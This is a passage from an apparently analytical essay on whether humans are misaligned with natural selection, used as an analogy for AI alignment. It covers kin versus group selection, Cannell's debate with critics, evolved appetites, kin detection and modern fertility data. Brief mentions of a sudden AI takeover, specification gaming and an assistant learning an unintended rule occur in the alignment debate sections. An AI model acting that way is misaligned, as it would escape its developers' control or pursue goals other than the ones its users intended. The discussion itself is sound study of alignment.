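where N is the maximum size of a group, n is the number of groups, m is the chance that a newborn migrates and q is the chance that a full group splits. With 100 groups of 10, and migration half as likely as splitting, the benefit must exceed 1.6 times the cost. Traulsen and Nowak presented this as a distinct process and wondered whether the methods of kin selection could reproduce it. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, derived the same inequality from inclusive fitness. Migration and splitting are so rare in the model that everyone in a group descends from one ancestor by the time groups compete, so relatedness within groups is 1.

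Some biologists still reject the equivalence. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, accepts it when the effects of cooperation are additive. He rejects it when cooperation is beneficial only if enough others join in, because Hamilton's rule can then fail. Kramer and Meunier answer that such objections compare a narrow version of kin selection with a general version of group selection. They also report a different objection from Simon and colleagues, who argue that kin selection models miss the long-run effects of groups splitting, merging and dying out at irregular times. The standard proof of equivalence defines a group's fitness as the average fitness of its members, so it does not cover models that count how many new groups a group founds.

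The same equation can also describe two processes with different causes. In *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*, according to Brusse and Sterelny's review, Birch places populations on two scales. K measures how far kinship makes social partners genetically alike, and G measures how sharply the population divides into separate, lasting groups. Kin selection is the better description when K is high and G is low, and group selection is better when K is low and G is high. A colony of clones is high on both, so either description fits.

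The equivalence means that counting group effects does not bring human behaviour any closer to maximizing fitness. Inclusive fitness already includes a person's effects on other members of the group, weighted by relatedness, so a separate bonus for helping the group would count the same births twice. The weights also become small in large groups. If the average relatedness within a town, measured against the wider population, were 0.01, a childless benefactor would have to bring about 100 extra births in the town to match having one child.

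Beheim and Bell (2024) note in *Why cultural distance can promote* that human groups differ much more in culture than in genes. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports that, when ethnolinguistic groups are compared in pairs, 9% to 22% of the variation in cultural traits is between groups. Competition between groups could therefore spread norms, but culture is a second inheritance system, and a successful norm need not increase the genetic fitness of the people who follow it.

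If Simon and colleagues are right, selection between groups may add something that inclusive fitness leaves out. A defender of human behaviour would then have to show that people with few children make their groups less likely to die out or more likely to found new ones. Making their groups richer or more pleasant to live in would not be enough. Competition between groups also doesn't guarantee members who serve the group well. Kramer and Meunier explain that kin selection theorists define group adaptation as requiring conflict within the group to be absent or completely suppressed, as it is among clones.

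### Cannell's case for the species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell counts humanity as an alignment success. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score of more than 10,000, but cites no source for the figure. Since there are about eight billion people, the figure is correct if a typical great ape species has fewer than 800,000 members.

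It probably does. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lists seven species of great ape besides humans. The rarest is the Tapanuli orangutan, with around 800 individuals according to Discover Wildlife's *The world's 25 most endangered primates*. An older report in the South China Morning Post gives 5,000 for the eastern gorilla. Humans outnumber the Tapanuli orangutan by about ten million to one and the eastern gorilla by about 1.6 million to one. Chimpanzees and western gorillas are more common and harder to count, but all seven species are Endangered or Critically Endangered, so a typical population above 800,000 would be very surprising.

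The ratio is still an odd measure of human success, because humans have raised it partly by reducing the number of apes. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* says that 13 of the 14 great ape subspecies are declining, some by as much as 7% a year, with habitat loss and poaching among the main causes. A population that shrinks by 7% a year halves in about ten years. If that happened to every ape species, the ratio would double even if the human population stayed the same.

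Cannell's argument does not depend on a precise ratio. He reasons that human brains have done the most to reshape the world over the last 10,000 years or so, while humans pursued proxy motives rather than fitness itself. If those motives had diverged badly from fitness, the resulting world should score badly on fitness. But there are billions of people, so he concludes that any misalignment has done little damage to fitness. A real failure would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. If this had happened before, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, but we have found none.

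He also argues that a collection of proxy motives may well produce more descendants than an explicit desire for fitness would, because a brain that runs on about 20 watts cannot work out the effect of every decision on its inclusive fitness. He does not think it matters if these motives fail in many individuals, since a population can do well even when most of its members do badly.

The lack of ruins is weak evidence. One commenter points out that advanced intelligence may be rare, in which case there would be no ruins even if it usually led to extinction. Cannell grants that we could not have found ourselves in a lineage that had already died out.

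He expects AI development to go about as well, because developers also try many designs in parallel and keep the ideas that work. But he makes an exception for an AI system that suddenly takes over the world, which he compares to a medieval person who gains magical powers. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the world this person made would still score reasonably well on inclusive fitness, and considers the remaining risk high. So his argument from averages offers little reassurance about the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, though he thinks one is unlikely.

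### Copies and relative frequency

The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre replies that Cannell counts the wrong thing. Selection promotes gene variants that increase their relative frequency, not their number of copies. Suppose 100 carriers of a variant leave 1.5 copies each, and 900 non-carriers leave 2 copies each of the alternative. The variant rises from 100 copies to 150, but the alternative rises from 900 to 1,800, so the variant's share falls from 10% to 7.7%. After ten generations at these rates, the variant has nearly 5,800 copies but a share of about 0.6%.

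In TekhneMakre's own example, gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy of it makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse, so its carriers reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy makes everyone reproduce slightly more. Gene A takes over, even if the species goes extinct as a result, and B disappears. If selection favoured large numbers, B would spread instead.

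TekhneMakre adds that this depends on the environment supporting only a fixed number of organisms, and that selection comes closer to favouring raw numbers while a species is still expanding. TekhneMakre concedes more than necessary here, because within a single mixed population the carriers of A outbreed everyone else whether the total is growing or shrinking, so A gains share either way.

One of Cannell's supporters considers relative frequency an absurd measure of success, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. The reply in the comments is that natural selection has no foresight and does not avoid extinction. Cannell answers that species and local populations also compete, which works against such genes. This is group selection again, and the same condition applies. TekhneMakre accepts that such competition happens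 but says that selection among gene variants within a species accounted for the vast majority of selection's effect.

TekhneMakre has the stronger biological argument on this point, but relative frequency can't show that humanity as a whole has failed either. The shares of a gene's variants always add up to 100%, whether the species has ten thousand members or eight billion, so population growth is not a success by this measure, nor would a decline be a failure. Only individuals can miss a chance to raise the share of their own variants, and if everyone took that chance equally, no share would change.

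In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre asks whether people who left no children would have had some if they had tried. Many obviously would have. Cannell considers this irrelevant because, in terms of selection, a decision not to reproduce and an early death are just failures of different organs. He is right about the outcome, but the reason someone had no children is evidence about their motive. A person who could easily have had children and chose not to was evidently aiming at something else.

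The critics and Cannell also set different standards for success. Cannell counts anything clearly above extinction as success, and would call a future with a few million humans a partial success. Another commenter guesses that the future will contain about 1% of what evolution could have got from it, and calls that a failure. Cannell compares this to calling someone with $100 billion a failure at getting rich because $100 trillion was possible. A result of 1% is a misaligned outcome if judged against what was possible, but it is far from the extinction that the strong conclusion predicts.

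### Does evolution have a utility function?

Cannell and TekhneMakre held their dialogue in October 2023 to settle these disagreements. TekhneMakre first distinguishes two processes called evolution: the general tendency of things that copy themselves to become common, and the selection that acted on human ancestors over generations. The size of the human population may look impressive by the standard of the general tendency, but nearly all of humans' design came from selection among their ancestors, so TekhneMakre judges humans by what that selection favoured.

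TekhneMakre and Cannell then argue about what population growth can prove. TekhneMakre says that people develop technology for their own purposes, that technology brings power, and that a more powerful species has more members for a while. Such growth would follow from many goals, so it is poor evidence that people want to spread their genes. Cannell objects that "for a while" assumes the future decline the argument is supposed to establish. TekhneMakre replies that people's present intentions are also evidence, and very few people intend to maximize their fitness. Those intentions are good evidence of what people want, but they can support only a forecast of whether the population will decline.

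Near the end, TekhneMakre concedes that evolution has no utility function, so it doesn't really make sense to call humans misaligned with it. A utility function here means a ranking of possible long-run futures that guides an agent's planning. A program that searches for fast computer chip layouts is an optimizer, but it has no such ranking of outcomes for the rest of the world, and neither does natural selection.

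Cannell does not accept this. Programmers who write evolutionary algorithms give them a fitness function, and he argues that natural selection likewise changes populations in a consistent direction, which is its utility function in the only sense he needs. TekhneMakre grants that selection optimizes, but distinguishes two relationships:

- An agent is *selection-misaligned* with the process that produced it if the process selected for one thing and the agent tries to achieve another.
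- An agent is *values-misaligned* with another agent that made it if it pursues its own goals at the expense of its maker's.

Humans can be selection-misaligned with human evolution, but they cannot be values-misaligned with it, because it has no values.

The weak conclusion still holds after the concession, since it requires only a selection criterion and a system with a different goal. But the analogy becomes narrower, because AI developers have goals of their own as well as a training score, and evolution has nothing that corresponds to those goals. Evolution can illustrate a system that departs from its training score, but not specification gaming, where the score itself is wrong.

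### Existence as the criterion

The AI researcher Katja Grace proposes a much broader criterion. She argues that natural selection, in its most general sense, favours whatever tends to exist. Examples include genes that promote survival and reproduction, tools that people can easily copy, ideas that stay in the mind and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. By this standard humans may be doing astonishingly well, because they have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. Grace accepts that they may destroy themselves first, but she finds it striking that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago have brought them this far.

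Critics reply that this is group selection under another name. The Price equation has no term for a population's continued existence, and variants like gene A can spread even if they drive their own population to extinction. Even if humanity survives for a long time, that is not what selection among human ancestors favoured.

A separate reply is that survival helps with almost any goal. A composer who wants to finish a symphony and a missionary who wants to convert a continent both need to stay alive and benefit from more resources. So human survival is weak evidence that people inherited selection's criterion as a goal. The same reasoning limits what Grace's argument can offer AI developers. They would have good reason for optimism if they wanted only an AI system that would survive and spread, but they want it to do particular things for people, which most goals do not require.

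Existence is also too easy a test. In a reply to Cannell, TekhneMakre warns against declaring an extreme result of a search to have been its target all along. By that reasoning, no search could ever miss its target. Even a cold, dead universe would do very well by Grace's standard, because it would last almost indefinitely.

### Many objectives, one history

Biology can rule out some of these criteria. When total numbers and relative frequency diverged, as when trees replaced more fruitful bushes, selection followed relative frequency. But other criteria never diverged in the past, so studying human ancestors cannot show which of them selection followed.

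A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* gives several possible descriptions of what evolution has rewarded so far: the number of future copies of a gene in literal DNA, in DNA or accurate computer simulations of it, in any material that does the same job as DNA, and so on without end. Every ancestor who did well by one of these descriptions did equally well by the others, because DNA was the only material available. The same choice arises if we count a gene's share rather than its number of copies.

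People who replaced their DNA with a synthetic molecule, or moved their minds onto computers, would score zero by the first description but might score very highly by the third. Cannell thinks it is obvious that what matters is the information, not the material. The commenter sees no fact about evolution that settles the question, and thinks anyone who uses the analogy has to argue for the description that most resembles AI training.

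The e-mail assistant had a similar problem, since "put urgent messages first" and "put the head of department first" both fitted all of its training data. The company could say which rule it had intended, but natural selection had no intended rule. People who gave up DNA would therefore be a success under some descriptions of what selection rewarded and a complete failure under others, though all of these descriptions fit the same evolutionary history.

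## Why selection builds motives other than fitness

Human ancestors wanted food, warmth, sex, respect and safe children, but none of them wanted copies of their DNA or a larger share of the gene pool. A simpler design seems possible, in which a creature cares only about its genetic contribution to later generations and eats, mates and makes friends only to increase it. Evolutionary psychologists and economists have tried to explain why selection did not produce such a creature. Their explanations affect how much we can infer from humans about other trained systems.

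### Carrying out adaptations

In the 1980s, some anthropologists studied human customs by counting children. They asked, for example, whether Tibetans who shared a spouse left more descendants than they otherwise would have. Many of them assumed that people strive for reproductive success, knowingly or not. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that no mind could work that way. Robin Dunbar had suggested that varied social customs might all express one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons likens this to a chess program whose only rule is "win", which is correct but doesn't help anyone choose a move.

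In Symons's view, people have many separate mechanisms, each of which spread because it did a particular job for their ancestors. A taste for sugar is one of these adaptations, whether or not it benefits anyone today. He also gives the example of the Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours, and walked home the same day with a twelve-hour supply. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men had less success in finding wives. Symons sees no reason to expect smoking to raise fitness, because the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them.

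Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that animals' behaviour raises fitness today only to the extent that today's conditions resemble those in which the mechanisms behind it evolved. They attribute the opposing view, that animals pursue fitness as a goal, to a confusion between two levels. Selection tends to raise fitness, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, and people confuse this with the goals that animals' mechanisms really do pursue, such as staying warm. Tooby and Cosmides later summarised their position by calling organisms "adaptation-executers", not "fitness-maximizers", a phrase Yudkowsky quoted to his readers.

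If they are right, we can learn little about people's motives by counting their children. As Symons points out, people who step out of the way of trucks probably leave more descendants than people who don't, but that doesn't explain how they see trucks or why they move. High fitness would therefore not show that people want fitness. Symons also doubts that modern people have high fitness. Most people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and they know this because they can see couples of ordinary means raising very large families.

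The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller endorsed this view in the AI debate. He called Soares's argument that humans are not fitness maximizers mostly right and consistent with 35 years of research in his field. He said earlier biologists often modelled animals as if they maximized inclusive fitness, but hardly anyone took this as a literal account of how brains work. The field was less united than his account suggests, since Tooby and Cosmides wrote their paper partly because they thought their colleagues had begun to take the model literally.

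Miller also thinks brains don't maximize fitness in general because they lack timely, reliable feedback about it. He doubts that they lack the computing power. An animal that chooses a bad mate may not find out for months or years, and many invertebrates die before they see their young. An animal that tried to learn what raises its fitness would have to rely on late and unreliable cues, which rivals could fake to exploit it. Specific built-in preferences avoid this problem because selection has already eliminated the bad ones over many generations.

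Miller concludes that animals' drives serve their genes fairly well, but only after an immense number of failures, which would be unacceptable in AI development. A commenter replied that selection solves every problem by mass trial and error, even problems an engineer would find easy. The number of failures is therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to give a system the right goals.

### An economic model of appetite

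The chess comparison doesn't explain why we value things other than fitness for their own sake. A good chess program needs to know that rooks are valuable, but it doesn't need to be fond of them. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people care about food itself, instead of treating it purely as a means to having offspring.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer with a model of a single decision. A creature finds a meal that is risky to get and can take it or leave it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce.

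1. The creature succeeds with probability p if it takes the meal and with probability q if it leaves it. Selection favours taking the meal whenever p is greater than q.
2. The creature cannot see p or q. It receives a noisy signal about each and turns both signals into estimates using one fixed rule. Let δ be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q.
3. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and it also gets an amount of pleasure y from the act of eating. It therefore eats whenever y + δ > 0.
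4. Selection adjusts y. The best value makes the creature indifferent exactly where eating and not eating are equally good on average, so that E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0.

If the creature reads its signals correctly, the best y is zero. It should care only about success, because any liking for food for its own sake would cause mistakes. But if it misjudges the cases where the two options look equally good, some liking or dislike for eating will correct the error.

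In one of their examples, leaving the meal always gives a one-in-three chance of success, so q is 1/3. The creature doesn't know this, and its estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance of success from eating, p, also varies evenly between 0 and 1, but the creature sees it exactly. When the two options look equal to the creature, p is 1/2 on average while q is still 1/3, so eating is better by 1/6. A creature with no taste for food therefore passes up too many meals and succeeds 50% of the time. The best strength for that taste, y, is 1/3, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%. A creature that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time without enjoying food at all.

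Appetites in this model make up for part of what the creature doesn't know. Selection could supply the knowledge instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder. A few mutations can strengthen a sex drive or create a preference for symmetrical mates. It would take far more to build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that the odds vary with the partner's age and health. The model represents this limit by having the creature use the same rule for every signal. If selection could fit a separate rule to each signal, the creature would need no appetites.

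An appetite's strength also need not match the importance of its function. It depends on how badly the creature would judge close cases without the appetite. People can choose not to blink for only a few seconds, presumably because they seldom have good evidence that not blinking is wise. Courtship may need no pleasure of its own if people like sex and know what leads to it.

In an extended version of the model, the creature's satisfaction can also depend on what is in front of it. For example, people find it hard to resist cashews on the table but happily leave them in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can favour this dependence if creatures judge some situations more reliably than others. The model produces such inner conflict even though its environment never changes, so modern changes such as supermarkets cannot fully explain it.

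Rayo and Robson divide the information differently. Over a long evolutionary history, food has reliably helped people survive, but only the individual hunter can see where the prey is today. They prove that, under certain assumptions, selection can combine the two kinds of information by giving the hunter a utility function that adds a reward for particular actions to the number of offspring. The hunter then makes the best choice for fitness given both kinds of information, even though fitness is not all he cares about. If offered the trade directly, he would give up some expected offspring for more food.

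In both models, the best creature still values reproductive success directly, but it also wants other things. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a creature that put no value on reproductive success would do strictly worse. The models therefore explain why people want more than offspring, but not why someone would want no offspring at all.

Shared risk is another reason why selection may not favour the pursuit of expected fitness. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply this idea to AI agents that developers copy or discard according to their behaviour. Suppose one action is right in 80% of generations and another in the other 20%, and agents that choose wrongly leave no copies. An agent maximizes its own chances by always taking the first action, but a lineage in which every agent does this dies out the first time the second action is needed. In the lineage that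 grows fastest in the long run, each agent takes the first action with 80% probability and the second with 20%, even though it then chooses correctly only 68% of the time.

Happiness may also have evolved as a way to rank options. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) models it as measured against a reference point that moves with habit and with the success of one's peers, so happiness keeps returning to its usual level.

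### How people recognize kin

Helping relatives according to Hamilton's rule requires some way to identify them, but nobody can see relatedness. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposed that people unconsciously estimate it from two cues. A child who sees its mother caring for a newborn can be fairly sure that the baby is a sibling. A younger child cannot have seen this with an older brother or sister, so it has to rely on how many years they live together while growing up.

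To test this, Lieberman and colleagues asked 154 young people about their siblings, covering 287 sibling pairs. Participants reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other groups rated their disgust at the thought of sex with a sibling, or ranked how wrong incest between other people was. The samples included more than 600 people in total.

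In 185 of the pairs, the participant had not seen the mother care for the sibling as a newborn, usually because the participant was the younger of the two. In those pairs, more years living together went with more help. In the separate groups that rated disgust, more years together also went with more sexual disgust when the newborn cue was missing. Among older siblings, seeing the newborn with the mother had a correlation of 0.32 with help, or 0.22 after adjusting for years together. Years together had a correlation of 0.24 with help, but this fell to 0.04 after adjusting for the newborn cue. So people seem to use the more reliable cue when they have it and rely on years together when they don't.

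These correlations are modest, and the data are self-reported. The comparison among older siblings also depends on the 16% who lacked the newborn cue. But years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted how wrong participants thought incest was, and years with a sibling of the same sex did not, which makes a general effect of close or traditional families less likely.

The cues also predicted behaviour better than beliefs about relatedness did. Even when participants believed that a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, those who had lived with the sibling for longer tended to help more and feel more sexual aversion. Separate experiments on costly help to kin test whether help follows actual relatedness.

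Sexual aversion can misfire in the same way. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in communal peer groups. In Taiwanese "minor marriages", families adopted a girl who would later marry their son. Lieberman and colleagues summarize earlier research finding that people raised together in these ways married each other less often or, if they did marry, had fewer children and more divorces and affairs. They faced no risk of inbreeding, so any births they missed through aversion reduced their fitness with no benefit in return. However, this evidence comes from records of marriages and births, which measure desire only indirectly.

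Researchers disagree about when the aversion forms. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (2011) re-examines a claim that the first six years matter most. That claim was based on just 14 marriages within kibbutz peer groups. In eight of them the couple had joined the same group after the age of six, but in 12 they had joined it after the age of three, so the data fit a shorter period equally well. In Taiwan, wives had more children if their husbands' families had adopted them at a later age, which led to a claim that the first three years are decisive. Lieberman and colleagues found no sign of a sensitive period in their own data, where total years of living together predicted aversion better than the age at which living together began.

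### Wanting children and wanting inclusive fitness

Inclusive fitness was probably much harder for selection to instil as a goal than a wish for many children, because our ancestors could not observe the quantities it depends on. A woman could count her children, but to track her inclusive fitness she would have had to estimate her relatedness to everyone she helped and how many of their children would not have been born without her help.

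Replacing "have many children" with inclusive fitness widens the gap between what selection favoured and what people want, but it also makes the gap less surprising, because our ancestors had no concept of relatedness. The looser criterion is in this respect the better test for the evolution argument, since ancestors had everything they needed to want many children. Kin recognition complicates this a little, because selection did give them something that works like an estimate of relatedness. But that estimate governs how much a man cares about his sister and is not something he tries to increase.

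Soares uses three thought experiments to show how far people are from wanting inclusive fitness. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that serves the same evolutionary function better through calculation alone. In case you worry that potential mates would find you dull, the offer includes a boost to your attractiveness that exactly offsets the loss. In the second, your children are about to replace their biological bodies with silicon, and Soares asks whether you would feel that almost everything of value had been lost. In the third, you die immediately, and your atoms are used to make something that works only to spread your genes. A true fitness maximizer would eagerly accept this. Soares says he would happily die if his replacement pursued his own considered values, so death itself is not his main objection.

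These examples rely on intuitions, though ones that seem widely shared. The silicon example is the least decisive, because children who gave up DNA would still count as descendants under some descriptions of what selection rewarded, so a parent who welcomed them could still care a great deal about heredity. The offer to replace one's enjoyment of scenery avoids this problem, because it leaves the genes unchanged and makes them more likely to be passed on.

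People may still faithfully pursue the narrower goals that selection gave them. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight took seven such goals from a psychological model and rated how strongly modern people pursue each, with 10 meaning as strongly as their ancestors did. Dynomight describes these subjective ratings as made up.

| Evolved sub-goal | dynomight's rating | Reason given |
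|---|---|---|
| Physical needs | 9.5 | People avoid cold and hunger but often eat badly |
| Self-protection | 9 | Still strong, though people neglect risks such as traffic |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends but don't bother |
| Status | 10 | No loss of interest |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology offers substitutes |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Hard to compare with ancestral groups |
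| Parenting | 7 | Fewer births, but great efforts to have children |

The average score is 8.2. Dynomight chose goals that had plausibly helped our ancestors reproduce, to avoid treating whatever people happen to do now as the target. The goal closest to helping relatives got the lowest score, but dynomight's reasons for that score concern friends, so it is weak evidence about inclusive fitness.

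Dynomight draws two opposite conclusions from the ratings. The first is that people pursue the sub-goals well, but the sub-goals add up to something other than fitness. A Dutch sperm donor may have about 1,000 biological children, yet hardly any men try to do the same. Counting help to kin doesn't shrink this missed opportunity, since a man would need about 2,000 extra nieces and nephews through his full siblings to match it. The second conclusion is that evolution did rather well. Birth control could have ended reproduction, but people still plan for children and undergo difficult fertility treatment to have them. As in the dispute between Cannell and his critics, the choice between these conclusions depends on the standard of success, and the ratings can't determine which standard is right.

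### Missing concepts and limited genomes

A reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objected that selection could hardly have made people want inclusive fitness, because their brains had no way to represent it. Humans took some 200,000 years to arrive at the concept, and they still learn it only in their teens or later. The reader argued that language models, by contrast, absorb ideas about human values from the text they first train on, so developers can direct later training at a concept the models already have.

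People who learn about inclusive fitness still want ice cream. People often cite this in reply to the objection, but it doesn't answer it, because these wants evolved long before anyone had the concept.

A commenter in a related discussion gave a better reply. Our ancestors may not have understood inclusive fitness, but they certainly understood surviving grandchildren. A person who planned everything around having as many grandchildren as possible would have come far closer to maximizing fitness than people do. Selection did not make this people's main goal, even though they had the concept. The commenter would rather have a couple of grandchildren than none, but disliked the idea of a hundred, and said that wanting to read books influenced daily life more than any thought of descendants.

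The defender of the objection replied that selection could build a desire for a goal only under four conditions. People must sometimes want the goal and plan for it, they must carry out the plans, the plans must work, and genetic differences must be able to strengthen the tendency. Inclusive fitness fails the first condition because people lacked the concept. Grandchildren may have failed a later one, if people who planned too carefully for them did worse than people who followed their appetites. But the defender conceded that, for grandchildren, the missing concept explains the evidence no better than rival theories do.

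The grandchildren reply shows that a missing concept was not the only obstacle, but it does not show that selection strongly favored a wish for grandchildren and failed to produce it. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a motive is useful only where it changes a choice. Before reliable contraception, the desire for sex led to births and affection for infants kept many of them alive, so also wanting grandchildren may have changed few decisions.

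*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the genome limits which motives evolution can build. Genes guide the growth of a brain that then learns from its surroundings, rather than containing an adult mind. According to the post, genes plainly cannot guarantee that every adult, in any environment, will want one highly abstract thing. It compares the task to giving an AI system a goal only by choosing the network's architecture and training settings, which no developer attempts. Training adjusts the connections of the finished network directly, so evolution's failure would be very weak evidence that training must fail too.

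If the kin studies by Lieberman and colleagues are right, genes can reliably produce adults who care about someone they once saw as a baby in their mother's arms. Caring about a baby in one's daughter's arms does not look much harder to specify, since both depend on concrete cues that almost every ancestor would have met. A lifelong plan to have as many such babies in the family as possible would be much harder, because it would have to override hunger, fear and comfort in situations that no ancestor had faced. The limited-genome objection is therefore persuasive for inclusive fitness, less so for grandchildren, and weak for a simple attachment to kin, which selection did produce.

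## Demographic records of births and descendants

Attachment to children could keep people's behavior close to the selection criterion even if they never thought about fitness. Researchers can use birth registers to measure how well attachment still does this, by comparing the number of children people have with the number they could have raised. In a few places, they can also follow the same families for several generations.

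### Births per woman

Demographers usually measure family size by the total fertility rate. Our World in Data defines it as the average number of children a woman would have if, throughout her childbearing years, she had children at the rates recorded for each age in a single year. *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (CDC, 2026) reports 53.1 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. A woman who spent 30 years at that rate would have roughly 0.0531 × 30, or about 1.6 children. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports the same total fertility rate, the lowest on record.

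In countries with low child mortality, a population replaces itself without immigration when the fertility rate is about 2.1 children per woman. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so women need 2.05 children on average to have one daughter each. The rest makes up for girls who die before they can have children, so the replacement level is higher where more children die.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the newest UN revision as of November 2026, puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, fertility is below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which contain 68% of the world's people. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that humanity is now likely below replacement,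 which never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. The world's replacement level is nearer 2.2 than 2.1, so the UN figure is only just above it.

National figures are often much lower. Italy's fertility rate fell to 1.14 in 2025 (Istat, *Demographic Indicators*, 2026), the same as Japan's (Japan Herald, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*). The rate in England and Wales was 1.39 (ONS, *Births in England and Wales*, 2026). Finland's rose slightly to 1.30 (Statistics Finland, *Births 2025*), and South Korea's rose to only 0.80 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). A few rich countries are exceptions, including the Faroe Islands, where the rate rose from 1.9 to 2.1 in a year (Statistics Iceland, 2026).

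The total fertility rate can mislead when people change the age at which they have children. If every woman delayed her next birth by a year, almost no children would be born that year, but women could still end up with as many children as before. Roughly this used to happen in Sweden, where, according to Population Europe, the yearly rate rose and fell for nearly a century while successive generations still finished with 1.9 to 2.0 children per woman. The present decline looks different because women now of childbearing age show signs of having fewer children, and more often none. Statistics Sweden has cut its long-term assumption from about 1.9 to about 1.7. Timing may explain part of South Korea's very low rate. That rate had climbed to 0.88 by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births log double-digit growth for 6th month in June* (2026), but it would have to more than double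 to reach replacement.

Replacement-level fertility is not a threshold for natural selection. A gene variant whose carriers average 1.5 children becomes a larger share of the gene pool if everyone else averages 1.4. Low fertility is evidence that people are misaligned in outcome only if they could have left more descendants than they did.

### Fewer children, more grandchildren?

Having more children may not leave a person with more descendants. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds lay fewer eggs than they can because a pair with too many chicks can't feed them all, so the largest possible clutch doesn't leave the most surviving young. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring. For humans, the argument is that parents who have two children can give each of them a better education, a larger inheritance and better marriage prospects.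 The review *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes parents in competitive industrial societies as having fewer children to maximize those children's long-term reproductive success. It also notes research that points the other way.

If a couple has n children, and those children have g(n) children each on average, the couple has n × g(n) grandchildren. Having 1.5 children instead of 4 therefore produces more grandchildren only if g is more than 4/1.5, or about 2.7, times as high in the smaller family. If the children of the larger family would have 1.5 children each, the children of the smaller one must average more than 4. So a small family increases fitness only if the well-provided children have large families. They could instead have small families and pass their advantages on, but some later generation would still need to have many children.

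Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues tested whether low fertility maximized the number of grandchildren in *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995), using a representative sample of 7,107 men who lived in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993. Men from larger families had less education and lower incomes, so part of the trade-off was real. But men who grew up in small families did not have more children than men who grew up in large ones, so a rise in grandchildren per child (g) did not make up for the fall in the number of children (n).

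In traditional societies, more skill usually meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children, so parents who invested in their children's skills tended to have more grandchildren. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue that this link has broken in modern economies but that parents still respond as if it held. Education now matters more for wages, child deaths are rare, and money buys goods that compete with children for the family budget. People therefore have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximize their fitness. On this account, concern for a child's skills is a proxy motive that still works as it used to, but now leads to more education rather than more grandchildren.

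A study of grandchildren could miss a benefit that arrives later. Wealth might protect a family in a crisis two generations on. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson looked for such a benefit in Sweden. They used registers to trace the children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They recorded how well the descendants did at school and at work, and whether they survived, married and had children.

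Lower fertility was associated with better school results, more university education and higher incomes among descendants, especially in families that were already well off, but it did not help those descendants reproduce. According to Bolund's (2017) summary, high fertility did not harm the survival, mating success or reproduction of grandchildren or great-grandchildren. People who had more children therefore had more descendants at the end of the period. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) presents this as a rejection of the theory that low fertility increases reproductive success in the long run.

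Neither study was an experiment, and two biases could hide a real trade-off. Rich parents can afford both more children and more for each child, so the data may understate how much a large family would disadvantage the children of an average couple. Goodman and colleagues reduced this bias by taking social position into account. The second bias is harder to remove. Parents who want many children may pass on that wish, or genes that encourage it, so their children may have large families despite a crowded childhood. The studies therefore can't show exactly how many grandchildren a couple with 1.5 children gave up by not having 4. But the hidden trade-off would have to be very large to reverse the result, since g would have to be 2.7 times as high in the smaller family.

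In *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (2023), Young, Chesterton and colleagues used genealogies from two Swiss localities to estimate how much 2,230 people had contributed to the gene pool about ten generations after their birth. The number of grandchildren was the best predictor. The number of children explained 30% less of the variation but was unbiased, which means that people with large families did not systematically lose their early lead to people with small ones. Most of these people lived long before the modern fall in birth rates, so the study is better evidence about family size as a measure of fitness than about modern parents.

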